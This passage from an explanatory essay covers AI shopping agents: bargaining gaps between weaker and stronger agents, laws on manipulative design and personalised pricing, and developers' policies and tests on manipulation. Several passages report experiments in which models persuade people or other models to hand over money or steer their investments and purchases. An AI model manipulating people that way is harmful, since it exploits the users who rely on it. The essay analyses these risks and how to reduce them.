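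People with the weaker agent, Haiku, didn't seem to notice. On a seven-point fairness scale, where four meant fair to both sides, people rated their deals 4.06 on average with Haiku and 4.05 with Opus. Someone who sells a bicycle for $38 has no reason to feel cheated unless they know it could have sold for $65. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance.

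Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference, so people couldn't easily make up for a weak model with tough instructions. But this was a friendly market among colleagues, who each had $100 from their employer. A company that had trained its agent to maximise profit might take more.

Simulations suggest that the disadvantage of using a weaker agent varies in size. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), buyers with weaker agents paid only about 2% more than buyers whose agents were as strong as the seller's. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) simulated bargaining in supply chains. At least one side took a loss in 22.4% of the deals made by the weakest group of models, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest.

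As cheap agents improve, they will probably stop accepting loss-making deals, and then everyone can have that protection. The bargaining gap is harder to close because it depends on how the two agents compare. If the seller's agent improves as fast as the buyer's, the buyer may stay just as far behind.

Suppose a better agent costs £240 a year more than a basic one:

| Extra paid with the basic agent | Yearly spending at which the better agent pays for itself |
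|---|---|
| 2% | £12,000 |
| 12% | £2,000 |

This counts only spending on things whose price the agent negotiates. Even at 12%, a household that spends £1,500 a year on them would save only £180, so it would do better to keep the basic agent and overpay. A household that spends £20,000 would be £2,160 better off. The richer household would therefore get better protection, although the poorer one may feel its loss more.

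Protection would depend partly on who can afford the better agent. This would matter mainly in bargaining, because when a shop charges everyone the same advertised price, even a basic agent can compare it with other shops' prices.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two proposals to reduce the gap, but suggests that the problem won't be easy to solve. One is a basic agent service for everyone. The other is a credential system that would let agents deal only with others of similar ability. Credentials could work for two people trading a used bicycle, but a large shop has little reason to use a worse agent just because its customer has one.

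An agent that is free to use and funded by commission would also bring back the conflict of interest that a personal agent is supposed to avoid. Even so, an imperfect agent may be better than none. *The Agentic Web* points out that online platforms already have great power over their users, and that agents could reduce it.

### What the law forbids

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some manipulative AI. The ban covers subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, and systems that exploit a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. But it applies only if the system distorts people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm".

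A pensioner who loses their savings would probably meet that threshold, but a shopper who loses $39 a year to slightly overpriced products probably wouldn't, even if millions of others lost as much. Akbulut and colleagues point out that small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society. The Act's preamble mentions harm that accumulates over time, so repeated losses by the same person might count, but it isn't clear how large they would have to be.

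Consumer law has a lower threshold. The Digital Fairness Act would replace the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices and ban any online interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that a similar existing ban covers only online platforms, while the new one would cover every trader with an online interface. In some large cross-border cases, the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

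The proposal would also recognise that a serious misfortune can make someone vulnerable, which could help people who are grieving or newly divorced. Adults could turn off features that simulate a personal relationship, and minors wouldn't have them, according to Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026). Without these features, companion apps could be less engaging, but in the British trial most people who showed signs of dependence would probably have shown them with a cold chatbot too.

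All of this is still a proposal, which the European Parliament and the member states may change. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, the legal scholars Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) see significant advances in the proposal but question whether it will protect people effectively.

The rules on personalised prices are weaker. EU law already requires sellers to tell customers when they use automated methods to personalise a price, and New York has required a similar notice since November 2025. The Digital Fairness Act would also ban companies from offering higher personalised prices to minors or vulnerable people, as Kennedy van der Laan's *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains. But the ban would apply only if the seller was reasonably certain that the customer was in one of those groups, and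 sellers wouldn't have to collect extra data to find out. Anna, who paid £100 for what Ben got for £60, would get only the notice, though it might prompt her to look elsewhere.

In the US, the FTC relies mainly on older laws against unfair and deceptive practices, along with one that requires online subscriptions to have a simple way to cancel. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion in refunds, to settle claims that it had signed people up for Prime without clear consent and made it hard to cancel. Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, had earlier agreed to pay $245 million over designs that led players to make unwanted purchases.

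These cases show that manipulative design can be expensive for a large company, but the one against Amazon took more than two years to settle. The FTC also tried to introduce a broader rule requiring easy cancellation, but an appeals court struck it down on procedural grounds in July 2025.

Consumer law can help protect people from mistaken choices and false beliefs, at least when regulators can find the seller. It does little about true but selective arguments, and it isn't meant to stop honest deals that people want. If an AI company became too powerful by making millions of such deals, regulators would have to use competition law.

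### What AI developers promise

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangerous capabilities it tests for. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to change people's beliefs and behaviour substantially and systematically in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. That November, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached any of its thresholds.

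In Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, the same model influenced people's imaginary investments much more than slanted cards did. The two findings are compatible because the threshold concerns severe harm, which researchers can't ethically cause in an experiment. So a model below the threshold might still be very good at persuading people to invest in a bad fund.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on preparing for severe harm from its models. It said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

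The 2025 framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The FTC's highest estimate of total US fraud losses in 2024 was $195.9 billion, so an AI could defraud a great many people without approaching that threshold. A separate policy for catastrophes makes sense, but it leaves ordinary value extraction to OpenAI's other rules.

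OpenAI had also tested persuasion by having one model try to talk another into giving it money. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-4o succeeded up to 57% of the time in that test, but persuaded only 32.4% of the untrained people in their own version. Simulated victims may be a poor guide to how real people behave, although the people weren't paying with real money either.

Anthropic's usage policy forbids customers from using Claude for scams or fake reviews, or to exploit people because of their age, disability or economic situation. Such rules work only if the company can catch customers who break them, and they don't bind anyone using another company's model. They also fit poorly when a shop asks a chatbot to favour some ordinary novels over others, because that is much closer to normal salesmanship than to a scam.

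Developers could instead train their models to tell customers about instructions like these. The shop would then struggle to hide them, and customers would get the kind of warning that halved the chatbot's influence in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment.
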